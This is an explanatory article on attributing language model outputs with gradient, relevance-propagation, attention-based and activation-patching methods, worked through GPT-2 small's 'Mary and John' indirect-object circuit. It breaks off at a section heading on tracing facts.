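# Attribution in large language models: where explanations from activations and gradients succeed and fail

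## What does it mean to attribute a language model's output?

Attributing a large language model's output means scoring how much each word in the prompt, or each part inside the network, contributed to it. Researchers use attribution to debug wrong answers, look for biases and work out which parts of a network carry out a given task. Methods that look inside the model use activations, which are the vectors of numbers the model computes as it processes a text, and gradients, which measure how the output would change if those numbers changed slightly.

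Much of the foundational work uses one small example. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A human reader would say "Mary", because the sentence names two people and John is the one giving the drink. GPT-2 small usually predicts "Mary" too. The model is very small by 2026 standards, but researchers keep returning to this example because they know in unusual detail how the model completes it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still uses it as a test case.

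### From words to the next word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the prompt it looks up a vector, the embedding. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The model's 12 layers read from this stream and add to it. They never overwrite it, so the final vector at a position is a plain sum:

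final vector = embedding + all attention head outputs + all MLP outputs

Attribution to internal parts relies heavily on the residual stream being a sum, which can be split into its terms. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, extend this split to the model's output, so that each component has its own direct contribution to the score of each possible next word. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses attention heads and single neurons as its units for the same reason. The model rescales the stream before each layer and before the final readout, so the split is exact only if that scale is held fixed.

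Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value, which are all vectors, from the stream. The dot product of a position's query with its own key and each earlier key gives a set of match scores. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the corresponding values, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. Some heads in late layers, which Wang and colleagues named name movers, copy the correct name to the last position. The weight these heads give that name from the last position is 0.59 on average.

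An MLP layer consists of neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input vector and applies a nonlinear function to it. The neuron then multiplies its output vector by the result and adds it to the stream.

At the last position the model multiplies the final vector by another matrix to get one number for every token in its vocabulary, the logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Writing z(w) for the logit of token w, the log-probability is

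log p(w) = z(w) − log Σ exp z(v), with the sum over the whole vocabulary.

The second term is the same for every token, so it cancels when the log-probability of "John" is subtracted from that of "Mary". The difference between two tokens' logits therefore equals the difference between their log-probabilities. Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right and the wrong name. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

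A language model generates a response one token at a time, appending each token to the input before running again. The log-probability of the whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that each step is a classification over the vocabulary, so any attribution method built for classifiers applies to a single generated token. Long outputs raise further difficulties, but these don't affect the example here because "Mary" is a single token.

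### What a gradient is

Suppose we increase one activation by 0.01, run the rest of the model as usual, and the logit of "Mary" rises by 0.03. The ratio, 3, is approximately the gradient of that logit with respect to that activation. A positive gradient means a small increase in the activation raises the output, and a gradient of zero means a small change has almost no effect.

Measuring gradients this way would take a separate run for every number. The 14-token example prompt has about 129,000 numbers in the residual stream alone, counting one state per layer. Backpropagation can compute all the gradients in a single backward pass because they all describe effects on the same output number. It first computes how the output depends on the last layer's activations. To get the gradients one layer down, it multiplies how each activation in that lower layer affects the layer above by the gradients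 it already has, and it repeats this back to the embeddings. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary forward run. Developers use the same procedure in training, but for the gradients of the model's weights rather than the activation gradients used in attribution.

### The four choices behind a score

The question "Why did the model write Mary?" is too vague to answer with a computation. Someone must first choose a target, a set of units, a reference input and a kind of score.

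The target is the single number being explained, and even a simple task has several possible targets. Across 100,000 prompts of the Mary and John type, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task. If the target is the logit of "Mary", every component that makes names more likely gets credit. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" cancels out the effects of components that help both equally. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this target most among the usual ones, but warn that it can rise merely because the logit of "John" fell. Raw probability is more misleading because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise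 the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The units that receive credit may be prompt tokens, whole layers, heads, neurons or features. Features are directions in activation space learned by a second model, each meant to represent one concept. On the Mary prompt, token scores might point to the second "John". Head scores point to the 26 heads in which Wang and colleagues located most of the computation for this task. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and the name movers write out the remaining one. Both answers can be right. But tidy results for heads are weak evidence that the model is organised by heads, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat the unit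 itself as a hypothesis to test.

Something counts as a cause only compared with an alternative. In attribution, that alternative is the reference input, which can be a blank input, the same prompt with noise added, or a different prompt.

Attribution scores also differ in kind, as a toy case from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) shows in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the outcome is far more sensitive to the second investment. But if the investor put 50,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 52,500 and the second 10,000, compared with a reference of investing nothing. These contributions add up to the whole difference between the actual outcome and the reference, a property called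 completeness. The gradient is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, while the contributions explain the existing balance. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) accordingly describes plain gradients as unsuitable for explaining how much an input contributed to one particular prediction.

A third kind of score comes from intervention, which means removing or replacing one thing, rerunning the model, and recording the change. In the investment case, this score agrees with the shares because the formula is linear, but language models are not linear. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where either of two components is enough to produce an output. Removing only one changes nothing, so each gets an intervention score of zero, even though removing both destroys the output. A method that satisfies completeness has to divide the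 full credit between them. The gradient may also be zero for both. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses a one-variable function to show that an output can depend on an input and still have zero gradient at the point where it is measured. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled its name mover heads, other heads took over part of their function.

### Three ways to swap the names

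The reference input is the easiest choice to overlook, because "the same prompt with the names swapped" sounds like a single input but can describe at least three different ones.

| Reference prompt | Right answer | What changes from the original |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Which name repeats, and so both the identity and the position of the answer |
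| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | The position of the answer, but not its identity |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | The identity of the answer, but not its position |

If the target is the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", it falls from about +3.56 on the original prompt to about −3.56 on the first reference, going by the average, a gap of roughly 7. Because the prompts differ only in the second "John", a method with completeness must attribute the whole 7 to that token and exactly zero to "Mary", the word the model copied. The zero is correct for that comparison, but it does not mean that "Mary" played no part in the answer. Nanda studied nearly the same pair of prompts by copying the residual stream from one run into the other at each layer and position. The information that decides the answer stays at the repeated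 name through the early layers, moves in layers 7 and 8, and ends up at the last token.

The target barely changes between the original prompt and the second reference, so the token shares must sum to about zero. But much changes inside the model. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the S-inhibition heads mostly send a position signal that steers the name movers away from either the first name or the second. Swapping the order of the names reverses that signal. Copying it from the reordered prompt into the original should therefore steer the name movers away from "Mary", a large effect from a few heads even though both complete prompts lead to the same answer. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) found another difference, in a feature that marks a name straight after "and". This feature helps the name movers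 find "Mary" only when "Mary" is in that position.

None of this shows up with the third reference. The answer is in the same position in both prompts, so a component that carries only position information contributes nothing to the difference.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) measured how much such decisions matter. On 500 prompts, they replaced each head's activation with its value from another run and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the target and the first kind of swap as the reference, they found one of the three name movers, neither of the two duplicate-detecting heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads. When they used random noise on the repeated name instead of the swap, they found none, one and two. With the swap and the logit difference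 as the target, the counts were the same as with probability, but they found two heads that write against the correct name instead of one. All the heads they found belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped, so the setups differ mostly in which heads they miss.

### Attribution and decoding

Attribution is about what caused an output, while decoding is about what an activation represents, and the two are easy to confuse. A common decoding tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a model's activations. Another is the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to an intermediate layer. *PatchLens* (2026) distinguishes the logit lens, which reads the internal state, from activation patching, which intervenes on it.

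A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the networks' sentence vectors with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When one type of network started with random word vectors instead, its probing accuracy for tense dropped from 82% to 61%.

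These were older networks, but the same thing can easily happen in a modern one because of the residual stream. The stream is a running total, so whatever the embeddings add stays in it unless a later component cancels it. Each component responds to only some directions in the stream. If no later component responds to a direction, a probe can still read it even though the gradient along it is zero. A language model may also compute something at one token that matters only for a word several tokens later.

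Information that is easy to decode from a model's activations can have little effect on its output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that encode which category a thing belongs to, then pushed activations along them to see whether the model's predictions changed as intended. For organisms in the model Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right category 80% of the time but changed the prediction as intended only 12% of the time. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. A low success rate for steering doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the researchers may have found a poor direction for steering. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) directly compares different kinds of information the model might use to predict sequences generated by a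 hidden random process. Simple statistics about adjacent symbols were easy to decode, but intervening on a richer summary of the recent symbols affected the output more, which suggests that the model largely bypasses the simple statistics.

It is also a mistake to infer what a component does from a high attribution score alone. Nanda's experiment traces where the information about the repeated name travels, but he notes that a quite different computation could have produced the same result. To justify the label "name mover", Wang and colleagues needed a separate test, in which those heads copied the name they were given more than 95% of the time.

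The main families of attribution method make the four choices differently:

| Family | How it assigns credit | Usual units | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Runs one backward pass from the target, or averages several between the reference and the input | Tokens, any activation | Sensitivity, or a share of a difference in the averaged versions |
| Relevance propagation | Passes the target's value back layer by layer under rules meant to preserve the total | Tokens, components | A share of the target |
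| Attention-based decomposition | Follows the attention weights and the vectors they multiply | Tokens, heads | A share of what moves between positions |
| Patching | Replaces an activation with its value from another run, or estimates the result from a gradient | Layers, heads, neurons | The effect of an intervention |
| Feature graphs | Scores the links between learned features on one prompt | Features | The influence of one feature on another or on the output |
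| Input perturbation (the outside comparison) | Deletes or changes prompt tokens and reruns the model, with no access to its internals | Tokens, sentences | The effect of an intervention on the input |

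## How do gradients and relevance rules give credit to input tokens?

Take the Mary prompt, with the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" as the target and the prompt's tokens as the units. A backward pass returns 768 gradients per token, one for each number in its embedding, and someone has to boil them down to one score. One option is the length of the gradient vector, which measures how sensitive the target is to the token but has no sign. The usual alternative is gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the number it belongs to and adds up the products:

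score of token i = Σ x(i,d) · ∂F/∂x(i,d), with the sum over the 768 dimensions d

Here F is the target and x(i,d) is the d-th number in token i's embedding. The score estimates how far the target would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays constant as it shrinks. A positive score counts as evidence for "Mary" and a negative one as evidence for "John". The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

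### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Gradient times input assumes that the slope at the input's current value is the same all the way from 0 to that value, which is often false. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is 0 × 2 = 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

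Transformers have flat stretches like this too. When an attention head puts weight s on a token, the slope of that weight with respect to its own match score is s(1 − s). This slope is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 and about 0.001 at a weight of 0.999. So as the weight approaches 1, the gradient gives less credit to the match score that produced it.

Integrated Gradients (IG), which the same paper introduced, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. It then multiplies the average by the distance:

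IG(i) = (x_i − x′_i) × the average of ∂F/∂x_i over the points x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in output. IG always satisfies completeness because integrating the gradient along a path gives the total change in output along that path.

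In practice, a program takes the gradient at a limited number of evenly spaced points. With five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score comes to 0.8. The missing 0.2 is easy to detect because the scores should add up to the difference between the outputs of two forward runs. The paper recommends checking this and using more points if the sum is off. It reports that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, though it used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. At 100 points, IG takes about 100 times as much computation as gradient times input.

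Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but leaves open how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The first input is the smaller one all along the straight line between these points, so IG gives it the entire change of 1. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could switch to their new values, gives each input a half, because neither can raise the output alone. The IG paper calls a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". It argues that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but other researchers later found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give sets of conditions that single out IG. One set combines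 completeness with linearity, a zero score for any input the function ignores, and symmetric monotonicity.

### What is a blank text?

A black picture is a fairly natural reference for an image classifier. For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses an embedding of all zeros for every token, although no text corresponds to that input. The justification is that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents the limit of unimportance.

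Halfway along the line from the baseline to the input, every embedding has half its length and matches no real word. Llama models normalize each embedding before the first attention layer, which largely undoes the halving there, but the residual stream still carries the halved embedding. Later layers therefore receive nearly full-strength attention output mixed with half-strength embeddings. The gradients at these points are accurate, but they describe how the model behaves on inputs unlike anything in its training. The same paper raises this concern about Shapley values, which require inputs that are part reference and part original, and for text it applies to IG as well.

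When the reference is a real sentence, the path has real text at both ends, but the points in between still aren't text. If the reference replaces the second "John" with "Mary", the path is a straight line between the two names' embeddings, and its midpoint is not a word. The path doesn't affect the score in this case, because only one token changes and it gets the whole difference. The path matters when several tokens differ and IG has to divide the difference among them. A real reference gives a more meaningful comparison than a zero reference, which isn't text, but it leaves every unchanged word with a score of zero, where a zero reference would give every word a share.

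Even so, averaging helps. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) tested methods by deleting tokens in order of relevance and measuring how much the model's output differed between deleting the least relevant first and deleting the most relevant first. With Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text, IG scored 4.05, gradient times input 0.18 and random scores −0.07. With Flan-T5-XL on reading-comprehension questions, IG again scored higher than gradient times input, 0.77 against 0.27. But gradient times input overlapped more with the marked answer, 0.39 against 0.16, so its maps looked more sensible even though they were less faithful by the deletion test.

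### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the network apart instead of treating it as one function. It starts with the target's value, calls this amount relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time while trying to keep the total constant, a requirement known as conservation. In a linear layer, neuron j has the value z_j = Σ W_ji x_i + b_j. The standard rule divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

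R_i = Σ_j W_ji x_i · R_j / (z_j + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 6 and −1 to a neuron with the value 5, and the neuron has relevance 10, the inputs receive 12 and −2. If the neuron has a bias, the constant b_j, it also receives a share. An activation function acts on one number at a time, so all the relevance passes through it unchanged.

In a network made only of linear layers and the function max(0, x), these rules give the same scores as gradient times input, apart from the effect of the small ε. They therefore have the same saturation problem, and at x = 2 in the earlier example, the constant 1 gets all the relevance and x gets none. LRP differs from gradient times input only where the network has other operations, and a transformer has several. With a smooth activation function, for instance, LRP in effect uses the ratio of output to input,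 whereas the gradient uses the slope.

Several LRP rules have zero built in as the reference for a single operation, although LRP also appears to avoid the choice of a reference because it divides up the target's value rather than a difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* raises another objection, that two networks can compute the same function but get different LRP scores. This is a serious problem if the scores are meant to explain the function, but less serious if they are meant to explain how a particular network computes it, though the scores then depend on details such as the treatment of biases.

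### Where plain gradients lose track in a transformer

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons gradients give unreliable scores in transformers. Layer normalization, for example, divides a vector by a measure of its own size, so doubling the vector doesn't change the output. Gradient times input estimates the effect of shrinking the vector, which is also zero.

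Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its root mean square, about 3.54, gives (0.85, 1.13). For the first output, 0.85, gradient times input gives +0.54 to the 3 and −0.54 to the 4, so the scores add up to zero instead of 0.85. Achtibat and colleagues restate the general formula from Ali and colleagues, in which the share of relevance lost is Var/(Var + ε). With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, all but about a millionth of the relevance disappears. In models such as GPT-2 and Llama, every path to the output goes through a final normalization, so the loss affects everything upstream.

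*XAI for Transformers* fixes this by treating the scale as a constant during the backward pass. AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues' version of LRP, gets much the same result by passing relevance through the normalization unchanged. In the example, the 3 receives the whole 0.85 and the 4 receives nothing.

Attention needs two further rules because a head multiplies weights by values, and the weights come from a softmax. For each product of a weight and a value, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor. This is also the Shapley answer when both factors start from zero. The half that goes to the weight then has to pass through the softmax:

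R_i = x_i · (R′_i − s_i · Σ_j R′_j)

Here x_i is a match score, s_i is the weight the softmax produces from it, and R′ is the relevance arriving from above. Suppose two tokens have match scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and one unit of relevance arrives at the first weight. The first match score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives nothing. The other 0.76 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues defend the bias term because a softmax with all its inputs at zero still outputs equal weights, so part of the output doesn't come from any input. Earlier versions of LRP assigned all the relevance to the inputs or ignored the bias, and Achtibat and colleagues report that both approaches can become numerically unstable.

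The softmax rule is gradient times input applied to a single operation, so it also saturates. With match scores of 10 and 0, the first score would receive a relevance of less than 0.001. AttnLRP fixes the normalization problem, but when a head puts almost all its attention on one token, the rule still passes very little relevance back to the match scores that produced that attention.

Ali and colleagues avoid the softmax by treating attention weights as constants and sending all the relevance to the values. This should make a visible difference on the Mary prompt. A name mover head copies "Mary" from the value at that token, but it attends to "Mary" rather than "John" partly because the second "John" has changed its query. With constant weights, the second "John" can't get credit through the query, although changing that one word reverses the answer. It can still get credit by other routes.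 AttnLRP lets credit pass through the query, though saturation can limit it.

AttnLRP takes about as much compute as one backward pass. *AttnLRP* reports better faithfulness than the alternatives on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and the same pass also gives scores for neurons inside the model. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applied AttnLRP to prompts that ask a language model to write optimization algorithms, and found that the example code and the strategy instructions attached to it had the strongest influence on what the model wrote.

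The rules still have gaps. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing versions for transformers ignore the encoding of word positions, which breaks conservation and loses the credit that belongs to a word's position. Position matters on the Mary prompt, where the S-inhibition heads send mostly a position signal. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early LRP implementations for transformers left out the MLP layers, so results labelled LRP are not always comparable. Every new architecture may also need new rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid writing rules for each type of layer by attaching them to the basic operations that automatic differentiation software already records.

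### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights are convenient to use as an explanation because the model has already computed them, but they don't fully explain where an output such as "Mary" came from. Although the name movers put most of their weight on the right name, the model has many other heads. By the later layers, each position also holds information from many tokens, so a weight on a position is not quite a weight on the word at that position.

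Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, deals with the second problem by chaining the layers. If the last position puts weight 0.6 on position B in one layer, and B puts weight 0.5 on position A in the layer below, A gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 along that path. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the matrices from all the layers together.

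Rollout leaves out the vectors that the attention weights multiply and everything the MLP layers do. It uses only the attention weights, so the input tokens get the same scores whether the target is "Mary" or "John". In tests by Achtibat and colleagues with Llama 2 7B, it did worse than random scores, at −3.49 on Wikipedia text and −0.64 on film reviews. A variant that weights attention by its gradient, and so depends on the target, scored 9.79 and 1.61 on the same tests.

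Researchers were debating whether attention explains anything before today's large language models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer and found that the attention weights agreed poorly with gradient scores and with the effects of leaving words out. The researchers could often find a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero until the model's decision flipped, and found that gradients often predicted the effect of removing weights better than the size of the weights did.

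Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for each example separately, with the rest of the network frozen. They argued that such weights are not a real alternative explanation unless some trained model would produce them across a whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to produce such weights and found this harder than changing them one example at a time. The resulting weights were also less useful than the originals when they plugged both into a simpler model. But on some datasets, uniform weights worked about as well as learned ones, so there was little for attention to explain.

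The two sides were partly using different standards. Finding alternative attention weights undermines an explanation if it must be the only one that fits, but not if it only has to be one reasonable account among several. For large language models, the practical answer depends more on the architecture than on this argument. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* had already noted in 2017 that a word can also influence a recurrent network with attention through the network's memory, so attention alone is an incomplete explanation. The same point is stronger for transformers, where tokens can also influence the output through the residual stream and MLP layers.

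### Using the vectors as well as the weights

A head can put a large weight on a token and copy almost nothing from it, if the value there is close to zero. Decomposition methods allow for this by working with the vector a token actually adds. For one head, the contribution of position j to position i is the attention weight times the transformed value:

f(j→i) = α(i,j) · x_j W_V W_O

These contributions add up to the head's output, apart from a constant. The next step is to decide how much each vector matters to the sum. Its length is a poor guide, because long vectors can cancel each other. ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-Token Interactions) and Information Flow Routes both come from work by Ferrando and collaborators and use a proximity score instead. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, who build a method for longer outputs on the same framework,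 give it as

proximity(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

where z is one contribution, y is the whole sum, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is the amount by which y would shrink if z were missing. Suppose the contributions are (3, 3) and (2, −1), so y is (5, 2) and its size is 7. Without the first vector the size would be 3, and without the second it would be 6. The proximities are therefore 4 and 1, a split of 80% to 20%. Going by length alone, the split would be 6 to 3, because that ignores the fact that the −1 works against the total.

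ALTI, which needs no gradients, turns these scores into shares for each layer and combines them across layers much as rollout does. Information Flow Routes also works without gradients. It starts from the last position and traces backwards through heads, MLP layers and residual connections, keeping the most important links.

These scores measure how much of a token's information reaches the final vector. Pan and colleagues note that this is not a direct causal effect. A token can score high even if its contribution lies in a direction that makes no difference between "Mary" and "John". The method also treats the attention weights as fixed, so the second "John" gets no credit for redirecting a name mover's query. The formula sets negative contributions to zero, so a token that pushes against the final vector gets the same score as one that does nothing.

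| Method | Passes through the model | Do the scores depend on which next word is the target? | Can a score be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | One forward, one backward | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward | Yes | Yes |
| AttnLRP | One forward, one modified backward | Yes | Yes |
| Attention rollout | One forward | No | No |
| ALTI, Information Flow Routes | One forward | No | No |

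### Adding curvature

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine an attention-based score with two other measures. For each earlier token i,

score(i) = M(i) · (0.5 · S(i) + 0.5 · I(i))

M(i) is a form of rollout that counts only paths ending at the target position and includes the size of the value vectors. It works as a gate, so a token with no path to the target gets no credit. To compute I(i), HETA masks token i, reruns the model, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change, using the KL divergence.

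The new part, S(i), uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how each gradient changes as each input number changes. For 512 tokens in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, the full table would have about 4.4 trillion entries. HETA estimates the size of the relevant part by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, without building the full table.

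Two problems weaken the case for curvature. Pramanik and colleagues argue for it using a flat region of the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2), at the point (0, 0). Raising x₁ to 2.1 would change the output, but the gradient at that point is zero. IG from the reference (−1, −1) is also zero, because the output is 0 at both the reference and the input, which leaves no change to divide between x₁ and x₂. However, the second derivatives at that point are zero as well. In a smooth version of the function, far into the flat part, the curvature is about as small as the slope. Only the masking term changes the input enough to have a chance of detecting such an effect. The formula they give for estimating S(i) also leaves out interactions between tokens, which were another reason for using the Hessian, because both the random vector and the measurement cover only token i's own embedding.

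HETA has a large reported lead on Soft-NC, a test that randomly blanks out tokens in proportion to their scores and measures the change in the model's output. On GPT-J, with texts that place distracting sentences between related words, HETA scored 10.3 and the best rival 2.05. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this kind of test can favour methods with higher average scores, because it blanks out more of the text for them. This may account for some of HETA's lead. On a conventional deletion test with the same model and texts, HETA scored 0.60, the next best method 0.59 and IG 0.52.

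Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 paragraphs, each joining an irrelevant story excerpt to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. They score each method by the credit it gives the relevant evidence minus the credit it gives the story. On GPT-J, HETA scored 4.80 and the best competing method scored 3.60. The paper defines each method's credit as adding up to 1, so no score should exceed 1, and the published figures must be on some other scale.

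Activation patching provides a more informative check. Across 2,000 examples on GPT-J, HETA's ranking of tokens had a correlation of 0.78 with the effects of patching them, compared with 0.49 for rollout and 0.41 for gradients. Without the gate, HETA's correlation fell to 0.53. Part of HETA's advantage is expected, because its masking term already measures the effect of an intervention. Another test moved the evidence for an answer into a misleading context. HETA ranked at least one token of that evidence among its top five 86% of the time. This fell to 70% without the gate, 73% without masking and 77% without the Hessian curvature term.

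HETA takes a lot of computation, though it is hard to say how much. Pramanik and colleagues report that it takes 455 seconds to process 1,000 texts on one A100 graphics processor, whether the texts are 512 or 1,024 tokens long. Masking every token in turn would take 512,000 runs of GPT-J for the shorter texts alone. Even if the A100 ran at peak speed and reused the computation for the unchanged tokens before each mask, those runs would take more than an hour.

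## How do researchers find which internal parts caused an output?

Scores for the prompt's tokens don't show which heads and layers turned those tokens into "Mary". To find out, researchers mostly use activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. On the Mary prompt it works like this:

1. Run the original prompt, in which John gives the drink, and store every activation. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is about +3.56.
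2. Run a reference prompt in which Mary gives the drink. The difference is now about −3.56.
3. Run the reference prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one head at the last position, with its stored value from the original run. Later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.
4. Record the new logit difference, and repeat for every other component.

If the difference rises from −3.56 to −1.78, the patch has closed a quarter of the 7.12 gap, so the head scores 0.25.

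### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The steps above put original values into the reference run, which researchers call denoising. It tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer. The reverse, noising, puts reference values into the original run and tests whether the answer depends on the component. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can find different parts. In their toy example, components A and B feed into C, and C determines the output:

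| Patch on A alone | C needs both A and B | C needs either A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | No change, because B still has its reference value | Restores the answer |
| Noising | Breaks the answer | No change, because B still has its original value |

Patching C has an effect in all four cases, so noising finds every part of the "both" circuit, and denoising finds every part of the "either" circuit. Real models contain circuits of each kind. A late head that depends on an earlier one behaves like the "both" circuit, and a pair of redundant heads behaves like the "either" circuit.

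Denoising also favours late components, because a restored activation already contains the results of earlier computation. Suppose a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and outputs "Prize". Restoring only the neuron brings back "Prize". Restoring only the head has no effect, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Noising finds the neuron, the head and both words. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score responses, uses noising by default, with the preferred and the rejected response as the pair.

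### The circuit behind "Mary"

Patching an attention head normally changes everything downstream of it, so the result doesn't show which later parts the head acted through. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the routes by which a head affects the output. It lets the head's replacement value reach only chosen receivers, directly or through MLP layers, and blocks the routes through other heads. Their reference prompts had three unrelated names, which removed the information needed for the task.

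They worked backwards from the logits. Three name movers had the largest positive direct effect on the logit difference, and two heads had a large negative one. Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched those four, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John". They then traced what the S-inhibition heads read at the second "John". The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

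| Class | Role on the Mary prompt |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about "John" to the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | Look back from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition through the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the result to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
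| Name movers | Copy "Mary" to the last position |
| Negative name movers | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the prompts with unrelated names. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the original 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, even though it lacked heads that matter when others fail.

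A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still perform similarly. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But when the researchers searched for the sets that made the two differ most, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete. The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes in ways that were hard to interpret. The study also covers MLP layers only briefly. Disabling any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but disabling all of those layers together destroyed the behaviour.

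The best evidence for the mechanism may be a correct prediction based on it. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, a second mention of the correct name, "Mary", should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the correct name, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%.

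### Tracing facts, and editing them

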